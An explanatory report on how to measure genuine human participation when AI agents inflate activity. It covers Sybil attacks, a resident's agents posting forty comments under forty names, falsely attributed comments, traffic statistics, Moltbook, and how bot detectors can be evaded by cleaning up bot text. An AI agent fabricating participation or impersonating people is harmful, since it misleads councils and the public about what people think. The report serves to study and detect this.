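# Measuring genuine human participation when AI agents inflate apparent activity

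## What counts as human participation

Governments, companies and researchers learn what people want partly by counting what they do. A town council counts letters for and against a plan, an online shop counts reviews, a pollster counts answers and an exchange counts trades. Genuine human participation is the part of this activity that people carried out or authorised. Software produces the rest, and the two parts have become hard to tell apart because AI models can now write and act online much as people do. Measuring human participation means estimating how large the human part is and how many separate people are responsible for it.

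Automated activity is older than modern AI. A bot is any automated account or visitor, whether or not it uses AI. Examples include search engine crawlers, which index web pages, and scripts that post the weather every hour. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that acts online by itself, for example by posting, filling in forms or buying. Older bots mostly repeated fixed steps, and somebody had to write their text. An agent can read a proposed rule, pick an objection that fits it, word the objection differently each time and fill in the comment form.

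Two further terms describe ways of faking numbers. In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent participants. John Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for computer networks that protect a file by storing copies on several machines, a protection that fails if one machine can pose as all of them. In astroturfing, organisers make a campaign look like spontaneous public support. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) defines the political kind as centrally coordinated disinformation whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A firm that pays 200 real people to pose as neighbours writing in unprompted is astroturfing without a Sybil attack, and someone who opens fifty accounts to collect fifty welcome discounts is carrying out a Sybil attack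 without astroturfing.

### One comment, five ways of sending it

Suppose a town council proposes a planning rule that would allow four-storey flats on a street of houses, and invites comments before it votes. An objection arrives: the street drain already overflows in heavy rain, and more roofs and paving will make it worse. The same words could have reached the council in any of these ways:

- A resident wrote the comment unaided.
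- A resident used an AI model to draft or edit the comment, then sent it herself. This is AI-assisted participation.
- A resident authorised an AI agent to comment for her, and the agent wrote and submitted the text. This is delegated participation.
- One resident had his agents submit forty versions under forty names. This is a Sybil attack.
- Somebody sent the comment in the name of a resident who never agreed to it.

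The forty names and the borrowed name are both fabricated participation, meaning activity presented as a person's when no such person took part or agreed to it.

Whether a comment counts depends on what the council wants from it. The council may want information, such as whether a drain overflows, a headcount of people for and against, or a sense of how strongly they feel. An unaided comment serves all three purposes. An AI-assisted comment still gives the council a fact and a real opponent, though its polish is poor evidence of how much effort the person made. A delegated comment can add one person to the headcount, as long as that person isn't also counted for a comment they wrote themselves. People disagree about how much more the council can learn from it.

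The forty comments come from one man. He is entitled to be heard once, so the other thirty-nine don't count as participation. The borrowed name belongs to a real resident, but the council has learned nothing about her opinion. If she favours the flats, the council has recorded a supporter as an opponent.

The drain may still overflow, and the council could reasonably send an engineer to look. It would then be acting on an anonymous tip, which is useful but is not participation. The tip is less useful if it relies on personal experience, because "My cellar flooded twice last winter" is not evidence if nobody had that cellar. The Administrative Conference of the United States notes in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that false attribution can make a comment less informative when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge of the situation.

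The Conference, a federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, uses three categories of comments. Only one of them, "falsely attributed comments", matches a single one of the five cases. "Mass comments" include identical letters from an organised campaign, and 500 members who each send the same letter are still 500 participants. "Computer-generated comments" are those whose substance came from software, which could describe the delegated comment, the forty versions or the borrowed name, and perhaps some AI-assisted comments. So repeated wording or AI wording alone doesn't show that a comment is fabricated. The Conference took no position on how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments on each side.

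California has since written a similar line into law with SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It excludes AI systems and autonomous agents from the "persons" who may engage with government under seven state laws on records, meetings, rulemaking and land use. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), a natural person may still use AI or agents for their own engagement, provided its volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person took part. The law seems to allow AI-assisted comments and at least some delegated ones, and to forbid the forty names and the borrowed one. It is less clear whether it allows an agent with standing orders to comment on every planning item in the county.

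A definition of human participation will be harder to apply than to write. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), includes letters from opponents of the bill, who objected that officials had no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from people. They argued that officials would have to question commenters or intrude on their privacy to decide accurately.

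### Why totals once worked as a rough signal

If reading the council's notice, writing a comment and sending it takes half an hour, 300 comments represent about 150 hours of people's time. They could come from about 300 people who each cared enough to spend half an hour. A few people could always have written them all instead, but they would have had to spend weeks on it.

Let *c* be the cost of one comment and *v* the value that a resident places on being heard. Residents comment when *v* is greater than *c*, so a total with no false comments counts only the people who care enough to bear that cost. A campaign with a budget *B* can add at most *B*/*c* false comments. When *c* falls, the total becomes less informative, because it includes people who barely care and the campaign can add more false comments. With invented but plausible figures, $3,000 buys 200 comments from hired writers at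 $15 each, or 60,000 from agents at five cents each.

Douceur proved a version of this for computer networks. If each identity must show that it has a minimum amount of resources, an attacker with ρ times that minimum can present ρ identities. If the checks are not simultaneous, the attacker can reuse the same resources to present an unlimited number of identities. A comment period that stays open for weeks offers much the same opportunity. Douceur's paper opens by quoting the media scholar Judith Donath on the claim that people can have as many online personas as they have "time and energy to create", and AI agents relax both constraints.

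When AI agents participate, the number of actors no longer indicates the number of people. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe how a single user request can set off a swarm of copies, and cite a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. To assign legal responsibility, they propose tying every AI action to a human principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Counting human participants requires the same tie, because the number of agents doesn't show how many principals there are.

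Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how AI writing tools changed applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They scored how closely each application fitted the job post and used click data to see how long the applicant had spent on it. Before the tools spread, employers valued an application tailored one standard deviation better than average as much as a $26 lower bid, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. This was reasonable because tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

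Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which applications carry no signal. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Those two figures are outputs of a model, unlike the changes in employers' behaviour. The mechanism looks the same for public comments, but the finding applies to them only by analogy, because employers were looking for ability and a council is looking for concern.

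*Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) adds that the availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence even when its writer used none. If a resident spends an evening writing a comment without AI, her comment loses some of its value as evidence because the council can no longer tell that she did.

Totals were never precise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that major US rulemakings draw thousands or millions of comments, most of them duplicate form letters, which take their senders very little effort. Software can group form letters because they look alike, but agents can make each letter different. Voting never relied on effort in this way. Sanchez (2026) observes in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* that election officials register each voter and count each ballot once. Personhood credentials, digital tokens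 issued once per person, are meant to let websites count each person once too.

### The dispute over delegated participation

The case for delegation is that it could include people who would otherwise not take part. Most people affected by the flats, for example, will never read the notice. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, argue that human attention limits every form of public deliberation, and that an agent that knows a person's views can represent them in decisions where they would otherwise have no say. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar argument for people who lack the capacity to deal with the lawmaking that affects them, but accepts that society might not want agents to replace human participation entirely. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) goes further and treats such agents as a middle way between electing representatives and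 voting on everything directly, since an agent could express its user's preferences on each issue.

The opposing view is that effort was part of the message. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine, in *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that public engagement has always required "some friction, some effort", and that if AI reduces the effort to zero, officials can no longer tell what matters to people. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish three things that may be lost when an agent writes a resident's comment. Writing it herself is evidence that she cared, makes her think the question through, and is part of what makes the comment her participation, so even a perfect prediction of what she would have written could deprive her of a voice. They contrast these with a fourth view, on which only the content matters and delegation loses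 nothing.

Supporters of delegation make a good point that the effort people put into participating reflects their spare time as well as their concern. A retired homeowner can spare half an hour more easily than a nurse on night shifts. Sanchez cites a study of 115 California cities in which the people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than their neighbours. Agents could correct some of that skew or deepen it. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that they might broaden political participation or amplify the influence of elites, depending largely on who has them.

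The case for delegation is weaker on authorisation. On Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins discussions on a schedule, often without the user knowing at the time. Users can correct anything their agent has written for them, but only 8 of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. The opinions themselves give some reason to doubt that the other 83 were content with what their agents wrote. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than those that followed an interview on the topic (average similarity was 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is the closest match). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that some of the opinions agents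 submitted for users were the AI model's default answers.

People also seem to prefer speaking for themselves. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 746 participants on how to divide an AI safety budget. Participants preferred joining the discussion directly to being represented by an agent, and preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI system that then decided alone.

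The effect of delegation depends largely on what the agent replaces. If the resident would otherwise have written her own comment, delegation loses her effort and perhaps her thinking. If she would otherwise have stayed silent, the council gains an opinion it would not have had, provided the opinion is hers. A comment she read and approved before it was sent is close to an AI-assisted one. A comment her agent sent under a general permission shows that one real person has an agent, and perhaps roughly what she would think. It seems reasonable to count that comment as one person represented and to report it separately from the people who considered the rule themselves.

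### Four terms for detector errors

Sorting real activity into these cases usually involves a detector, meaning any procedure that flags some accounts or comments as non-human. Detectors make mistakes in both directions, and four terms describe the result. Take 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are in fact non-human (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
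| Human accounts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of a population that has a property. Here, that property is being non-human, and the prevalence is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of non-human cases that the detector flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of human cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are non-human, 80 of 125, or 64%.

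In the table, the false-positive rate is 5%, but the chance that a flagged account is human is 36%. People often confuse the two. They differ because there are nine times as many people as non-human accounts, so even a small error rate among people yields many wrong flags. Precision equals π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*), where π is prevalence, *s* is sensitivity and *f* is the false-positive rate, so it changes with prevalence even when *s* and *f* stay fixed. If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts were non-human, the same detector would flag 16 of them along with 49 people, and precision would fall to about 25%.

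The flagged share also differs from the true prevalence. It is 12.5% in the table, where the true prevalence is 10%, and would be 6.5% in the second population, where the true prevalence is 2%. Analysts who know the two error rates can correct for the difference.

All four figures also depend on a prior decision about who belongs in the top row. Suppose 200 of the 900 people used AI to draft their posts. A detector of AI-written text will flag many of them, correctly identifying the text as AI-written but misclassifying the people as AI agents.

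## Choosing what to count

Prevalence is a share, so measuring it requires choosing a unit and a denominator. "How much of this forum is human?" could refer to its accounts, its posts, the posts that people see, or the number of people involved. Even with a perfect detector, the answers can differ widely.

In an invented example, a forum has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are AI agents. Each person posts twice a day and each agent posts 38 times, so the 950 people write 1,900 posts a day and so do the 50 agents. Agents are 5% of the accounts but write 50% of the posts. If a person's post gets 100 views and an agent's post gets 10, people's posts collect 190,000 views a day and agents' posts collect 19,000, or about 9% of the total.

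Let *a* be the agents' share of accounts, *r* the number of posts an agent writes for each post by a person, and *w* the ratio of views of an agent's post to views of a person's post. The agents' share of posts is *ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*), and their share of views is *arw* / (*arw* + 1 − *a*). Here *a* is 0.05, *r* is 19 and *w* is 0.1. An analyst who knows only *a* can't work out the other two shares, because agents might post constantly or never.

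The number of people is also unknown. Suppose the 950 human accounts belong to 950 different people. If one outsider runs all 50 agents, the forum has 951 participants, and one of them writes half of its content. If 50 of the 950 people each run one agent, the forum has 950 participants.

### Matching the unit to the decision

| Unit | A decision it suits | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Request (a message asking a server for one file) | How much server capacity to buy, and whether to block or charge crawlers | One task can take hundreds of requests |
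| Visit (a series of requests that a site treats as one session) | What an advertiser should pay a publisher | A bot that imitates a browser looks like a reader |
| Account | Which registrations to check or suspend | Silent accounts count as much as busy ones, and several may have one owner |
| Post | How many moderators to hire | A few prolific accounts can write most of the posts |
| View | How far agents' posts reach an audience | Bots load pages too, so some of the audience may not be human |
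| Distinct person | How many people support a proposal | How strongly they feel, and whether they have anything new to say |

A moderator who deletes the 50 agent accounts in the example halves the number of posts but removes only 9% of what readers saw. Whether that is a large clean-up depends on whether the moderator was concerned about workload or about readers. The town council considering the four-storey flats needs to count distinct people for its headcount, but posts are enough if it only wants to learn about the drain.

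The denominator needs a time period as well. The number of accounts ever registered can be far larger than the number active this month, so operators who want their site to look large have a reason to publish the first. The counter also has to work, and the one on regulations.gov, the US government's site for public comments, sometimes failed.

### Why published traffic figures disagree

Most of the widely quoted figures on bots measure web traffic, probably because the firms that carry or protect traffic can count it automatically. Four of these figures seem to contradict one another. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that bots made 57.6% of requests in early June 2026, according to Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) puts bots at 53% of the traffic seen by its security business Imperva in 2025. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition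 Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025. In *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, written for HUMAN Security, Edwards (2026) reports that traffic from AI agents grew 7,851% in a year.

| Firm | What it observes | Non-human traffic in its figure | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages on its customers' sites | Anything its software rates as likely automated | Bot blocking, and tools for charging crawlers |
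| Imperva (Thales) | Traffic to the sites and applications it protects | All bots, harmless or malicious | Protection against bots |
| TollBit | Visits to publishers in its network | AI bots only | A paywall that charges AI bots |
| HUMAN Security | Interactions with about 1,200 customers | AI agents only | Software that vets AI agents |

Cloudflare's figure is the easiest to misread. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced on 3 June that bots had passed human traffic online for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics site, describes the figure more narrowly in its *Worldwide Overview*, as the share of requests for HTML pages. An HTML file holds a page's text and structure. A person's browser usually fetches that file and then the images, scripts and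 fonts that go with it, while many crawlers fetch only the HTML.

TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) found that bots made 35.2% of all requests on the same network in the week of 15 to 22 June. The two numbers are compatible if people generate about 2.5 times as many total requests per HTML page as bots do.

HTML requests are a sensible way to count pages loaded, since counting every request would count a page with fifty pictures fifty-one times, but they don't measure all traffic. The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of presenting the HTML figure as a fact about the whole internet, and its complaint about his wording is fair.

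The claim that bots have overtaken people for the first time is weaker. Cloudflare's review of 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025) reported that non-AI bots alone made half of all HTML requests at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than people did. PPC Land put the human share for 2025 at 43.5%, about the same as in June 2026. Prince conceded that the date of the crossover was unclear because the data were "a bit messy". Thales reported that bots were ahead for the second year running in 2025, but they have not yet overtaken people in Cloudflare's count of all requests.

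All of these shares also depend on how the firm labels a request. Cloudflare gives each request a score and treats 1 to 29 as automated and 30 or above as human. TechnologyChecker noticed that the bot share jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026 and stayed there, with jumps on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. It suggests that Cloudflare probably changed what it classifies as automated, which seems more likely than bots in unrelated countries all changing their behavior at once. Thales reports that the AI-driven requests it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day, but it adds in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots in the same year, so some of the rise may come from better detection.

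Imperva's 53% also comes from sites that a security firm protects. TechnologyChecker argues that these sites see more automated abuse than the average website because it concentrates on the login pages, checkouts and other services that such firms defend. That would raise the figure, while bots that Imperva fails to recognise would lower it. Thales acknowledges that its analysis of AI traffic covers only traffic that identifies itself or triggers a security rule.

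TollBit's ratio of one visit in 32, or about 3%, is far below 53% mainly because it leaves out non-AI bots. Cloudflare found that AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests on average in 2025, but its denominator includes other bots. Counting only AI bots and people, as TollBit does, raises Cloudflare's figure to about 9%. The gap between 3% and 9% could come from the difference between a visit and a request or from the choice of sites.

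This kind of ratio can also rise because human visits fall. Digiday reports that TollBit's ratio went from 1 in 50 to 1 in 31 between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, an increase of about 60%. Human visits fell by about 4% over the same period, so AI bot visits grew by roughly 55%. The drop in human visits had only a small effect here, but if a publisher lost half its readers, its ratio would double with no change in bot activity.

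HUMAN Security's 7,851% growth rate means that agent traffic multiplied by about 80. The starting point was so low that agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). AI-driven traffic is itself a small part of all traffic. If its share were about 4%, as it was for Cloudflare's HTML requests, agents would account for less than 0.1% of all traffic, though this estimate mixes two firms' data and is very rough. Most of the agents were shopping, with product and search pages accounting for 77% of their activity.

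All four firms sell something that is worth more if customers believe bots are widespread. Cloudflare's finance chief predicted on an August earnings call that bots could generate 1,000 times more traffic than people (TechSpot, *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"*, 2026). This interest probably affects which measurements the firms put in headlines, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. There is also no neutral total to check them against. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites the PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang as saying that no standard measure exists, since no single provider can see activity across the whole web.

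### How one question becomes hundreds of page loads

Agents inflate traffic partly because they read many more pages than people do. In TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says*, Prince gives the example of a person shopping for a digital camera, who might visit five websites. He said an agent doing the same job will often visit 1,000 times as many, which would be 5,000. On IBM's podcast, Sandi Besen, a researcher at the company, gave a more modest figure of about 20 searches for each question to a research agent. Each search can lead to several pages, so one question could plausibly produce a few hundred page loads.

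Suppose 100 people each load five pages by hand in a day, and two of them also ask an agent a question that takes 300 page loads to answer. The agents load 600 pages and the people 500. Agents account for about 55% of page loads, although the same 100 people are using the web and each agent is working for one of them.

An agent that reads 300 pages of a forum and writes nothing adds 300 requests to the bot traffic but does not change the discussion. An agent that posts forty comments may need only a few dozen requests, too few to stand out in a busy site's totals. The bot share of traffic could therefore double while people still wrote every post, or stay flat while agents took over the comments. Finding out who is speaking in a forum requires looking at its posts and accounts.

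People also do things online that produce few page loads. They still spend more time than bots in apps, video streams and endlessly scrolling feeds, according to Tom's Hardware. Some activity that looks automated comes from a person using a tool. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the examples of an executive whose browser summarises the news, a fan who automates a ticket purchase for the moment sales open, and a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader.

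### One sample of web pages, two answers

The choice of denominator matters just as much for text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 snapshot by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of all the pages, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

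The 10% and 35% figures differ because the web is full of old pages that no AI model could have written. The 10% would suit a researcher who draws pages at random from the whole archive. Someone who wants to know what publishers are adding now needs the 35%, but that figure covers only recent pages with a publication date in their code. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, and these aren't a random selection. The 35% therefore describes at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages. It happens to match the share that Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found among newly published websites.

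The overall flag rate of 10% offers a check on how typical the dated pages are. Among dated pages, the detector flagged about 1% of those from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake, and 35% of those published since. If the same rates held for all pages, about 26% of the sample would date from after ChatGPT appeared. The real share may well be higher, because the snapshot was taken more than three years after that. If so, recent pages without dates must be flagged less often than recent pages with them, and 35% is too high for recent pages in general.

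An average for the whole web is also a poor guide to any one part of it. In early 2026 the detector flagged about one in ten pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org and around 1% on .edu and .gov. It flags pages with signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing, so a shop owner's page with product descriptions polished by a model counts the same as a page from an automated site with no human editor. These percentages therefore can't be read as shares of authors.

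### Agents and owners on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only, with people invited to watch. Agents there discussed their own consciousness and appeared to found a religion, and the site became famous within days. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Moltbook is a useful case because it reverses the usual problem, in that the site advertised its number of agents and people might have been pretending to be agents.

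In *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the security firm Wiz report that they found Moltbook's database open to anyone. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each. Nothing limited how fast an owner could register more, so a short program could have created millions. Even the 17,000 figure may overstate the number of people, because Wiz did not establish that each owner account belonged to a different person.

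Many of Moltbook's registered agents did nothing visible. Later in February, the homepage showed more than 2.8 million agents and about 1.5 million posts (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026), so over a million agents must have had no posts on the site, though some may have commented. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments over fourteen days and found that they came from 55,932 active agents. Four accounts had produced 32% of the comments. Moltbook's population was therefore in the millions if we count registered agents, in the tens of thousands if we count active ones, and smaller still if we count only the accounts that produced a large share of the comments.

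Some of the site's "agents" were people. Anyone could post to the site in an agent's name, and Wiz found no check that an agent was an AI. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a given post.

Li tried to separate the two by timing. The software that most Moltbook agents used wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. A person who prompts it makes the intervals less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, then classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this test, 15.3% of accounts looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between.

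The paper's abstract calls these shares of "active agents", but the method needs at least five posts per account, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had that many. The autonomous group contains 1,510 accounts, or 2.7% of all 55,932. Nobody knows how the method would have classified the remaining 46,000 or so if they had posted enough.

Li's main evidence for the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. That fits the theory, but irregular accounts may just have had more attentive owners, and the result doesn't show that those owners dictated the posts. Irregular timing was not significantly linked to promotional language or to the owner's profile. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement,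 but it also means that neither of the other two signals supports the timing test.

Even a perfect timing test would not show whose views an agent was expressing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some in detail and others loosely. An agent that posts exactly on schedule, with no one prompting it, may be repeating opinions its owner wrote a week earlier.

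## How accurate bot and AI-text detectors are

Li's timing test on Moltbook is a detector with one input. Most detectors combine many inputs into a score and classify an account as a bot if its score is above a chosen cut-off. To build one, researchers label a collection of accounts as bots or people, train software on some of them to separate the two groups, and test it on the rest. The published accuracy is the share of test accounts that the detector labels correctly, so it applies to one collection of accounts and usually one cut-off. It can be a poor guide to how well the same detector would work on other accounts a year later.

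### Account history and content

Detectors that judge one account at a time draw on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Examples | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Age of the account, number of followers, whether the owner has written a description | An old account that has changed hands |
| Timing | Posts per day, regularity of the gaps between posts | An agent that posts only when its owner prompts it |
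| Network | Who follows, answers and reposts whom | An account with few connections |
| Content | Links, hashtags, vocabulary, style | Fluent text from a language model |

The kinds of data used to detect bots differ a good deal in how much they contribute to accuracy. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, took 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, 43% of them bots, and trained three classifiers. One used 24 measures of account history, such as the account's age and its ratio of friends to followers. Another used 12 measures of content from the account's description and a single post, and the third used both sets. Katyal then tested the classifiers on 730 accounts not used in training.

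| Evidence used | People wrongly flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | 14 of 416 (3.4%) | 37 of 314 (11.8%) |
| Content | 54 of 416 (13.0%) | 101 of 314 (32.2%) |
| Both | 9 of 416 (2.2%) | 32 of 314 (10.2%) |

Account history contributed most of the accuracy. At these error rates, if 15% of a population were bots, 82% of the accounts flagged by the history classifier would be bots, compared with 48% of those flagged on content alone.

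Katyal also imitated what a language model could do for a bot's operator, though without using one. Removing surplus links, hashtags and capital letters from the bots' posts lowered the content classifier's chance of scoring a random bot above a random person from 84% to 79%. Replacing the bots' content measures with values drawn from human accounts lowered it to 47%, slightly worse than chance. The history classifier's performance held steady because it does not use the text.

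A related test supports this. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, replaced the text of selected bots with matching text from people. Their text-only classifier then performed much worse, while the network evidence remained reliable. Katyal credits Ferrara's *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023) with the underlying argument that the clumsy wording that gave older bots away came from the templates and small models their operators used, and isn't inherent to automation.

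Katyal's sample probably makes all three classifiers look more accurate than they are. About 46% of its human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and the data predate the sale of those badges in late 2022. The average human account was also about 990 days older than the average bot. A person who joined last month and has twelve followers looks more like the sample's bots than its humans, so the false-positive rate for newcomers may be higher than 3.4%.

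### Why a score of 99% may not carry over

Other published figures are much higher. *FISSION* (Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish, 2026) cuts each account's history into consecutive stretches and trains a model to recognise which stretches belong to the same account. Only the last step, which sorts accounts into bots and people, uses labels. On Cresci-2015, a widely used set of 5,301 Twitter accounts, the method is 99.2% accurate. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, is 99.4%, which implies that it catches at least 98.8% of the bots, compared with 88.2% for Katyal's history classifier.

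The bots in Cresci-2015 are fake followers that researchers bought online. They did very little, with a median of 23 recorded events compared with 864 for people. Yang and colleagues scale their measures to reduce the effect of volume, but nine earlier methods in their comparison also scored between 96.5% and 99.1% on the same accounts. Because nearly every method does well on these accounts, a high score is little evidence that a detector would recognise an agent that posts every day.

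Researchers call the general problem shortcut learning, in which a model relies on rules that work on the test data but fail when the data change. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a set of fake news articles, describes an easy way to check for it. If a model still does well when given only small parts of the evidence, the benchmark is suspect.

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, ran much the same check on Twitter bot datasets. A single yes/no question, such as whether an account had used the word "earthquake", correctly labelled 98% of the accounts in Cresci-2017. That word worked because the dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters. In TwiBot-2020, asking only whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, within five points of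 the best published method. The people who assembled that dataset had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

Hays and colleagues then trained models on nine of ten benchmarks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each in turn. On six of the ten, the models' accuracy, averaged across bots and people, was between 52% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. They did best, at 77% to 84%, on three benchmarks that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. These models used only a few counts, such as followers and posts, so detectors that used more information might have done better on the benchmarks left out.

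There is some evidence that bot detectors trained on one dataset don't work well on another. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained five network-based detectors on Cresci-2015 and tested them on TwiBot-2020. Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 70%, while calling every account a bot would score about 56%.

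*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) attributes inflated scores to random sampling and proposes comparing bots with people who post just as often but show no sign of coordination. This harder benchmark would help because a detector could not succeed by separating busy accounts from quiet ones.

### Tests on accounts run by language models

The benchmarks above mostly predate bots that run on language models. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) used two newer datasets: Fox8-23, with 1,140 such bots and 1,140 people, and BotSim-24, with 1,906 bots and 1,000 people. On BotSim-24, eight of eleven existing detectors were less than 70% accurate. One of them, a rule-based tool called BotRuler, caught 99.9% of the bots, but only because it flagged nearly every account, including those of people.

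TRACE-Bot's detector uses an account's profile data, behaviour and post text. It represents behaviour as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and measures how much a compression program can shrink the string. Strings from repetitive accounts shrink more. The complete detector was 98.5% accurate on Fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24.

These are good scores, but profile data alone did as well on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24, at 99.0%. Behaviour alone scored 88% on Fox8-23 and 55% on BotSim-24. If a profile is enough to identify an account run by a language model, the results may reflect how the researchers collected the accounts more than how the bots behaved.

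Qiao and colleagues' results strengthen that suspicion. They trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on Fox-2023, which appears to be a version of the same collection as Fox8-23. Four standard classifiers that relied on profile data had F1 scores, averaged over bots and people, of only 23% to 36%, lower than random guessing by coin toss. The profile patterns that indicated bots in the older datasets must often have indicated people in the new one.

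A model that read the posts did much better on Fox-2023, with 89% accuracy, but was only 53% accurate on TwiBot-2020. General-purpose AI models were also unreliable. Without special training, GPT-5.4-nano labelled 40% of the Fox-2023 accounts correctly and DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 80% correctly, though DeepSeek was only 57% accurate on TwiBot-2020.

Qiao and colleagues' own method had the most encouraging result, with 96% accuracy on Fox-2023 and 80% on TwiBot-2020 without training on either. It has a language model summarise each account's posts, and its training discourages the detector from using clues that reveal which dataset an account came from. Detectors can therefore transfer to new datasets, though this one still misclassified one account in five on TwiBot-2020. The bots in Fox-2023 are about three years old, and today's agents run on far stronger models, so even the 96% is weak evidence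 that the method would detect them.

### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors analyze the text rather than the account that posted it. Some use a language model to calculate how probable each word is, given the words before it. People tend to use improbable words more often than language models do. GLTR, one of the older tools, checks how high each word ranked among the model's predictions. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the whole text with that of alternatives the model could have written. Other detectors are trained on labelled examples of human and AI text.

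*TRACE-Bot* also reports results for a version that uses only GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT scores across all of an account's posts. Its accuracy was 82% on Fox8-23 and 79.5% on BotSim-24. The published precision and sensitivity imply that it wrongly flagged about 25% of the people in Fox8-23 and about 20% of those in BotSim-24. These error rates are far too high for counting human participants. *TRACE-Bot* treats the scores as supporting evidence, partly because such tools can fail when someone has prompted a model to disguise its text.

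The detector in the Pew Research Center's study of web pages looked much better, flagging only about 1% of pages dated before ChatGPT's release. It was a different tool, and web pages usually give a detector more text to analyze than tweets do. A strict cut-off can also lower the false-positive rate but make a detector miss more AI text, which a test on old pages can't measure.

Short texts and edited texts are hard to classify, and both are common in public participation. A resident's comment may be only three sentences long, and she may have asked a model to correct her grammar.

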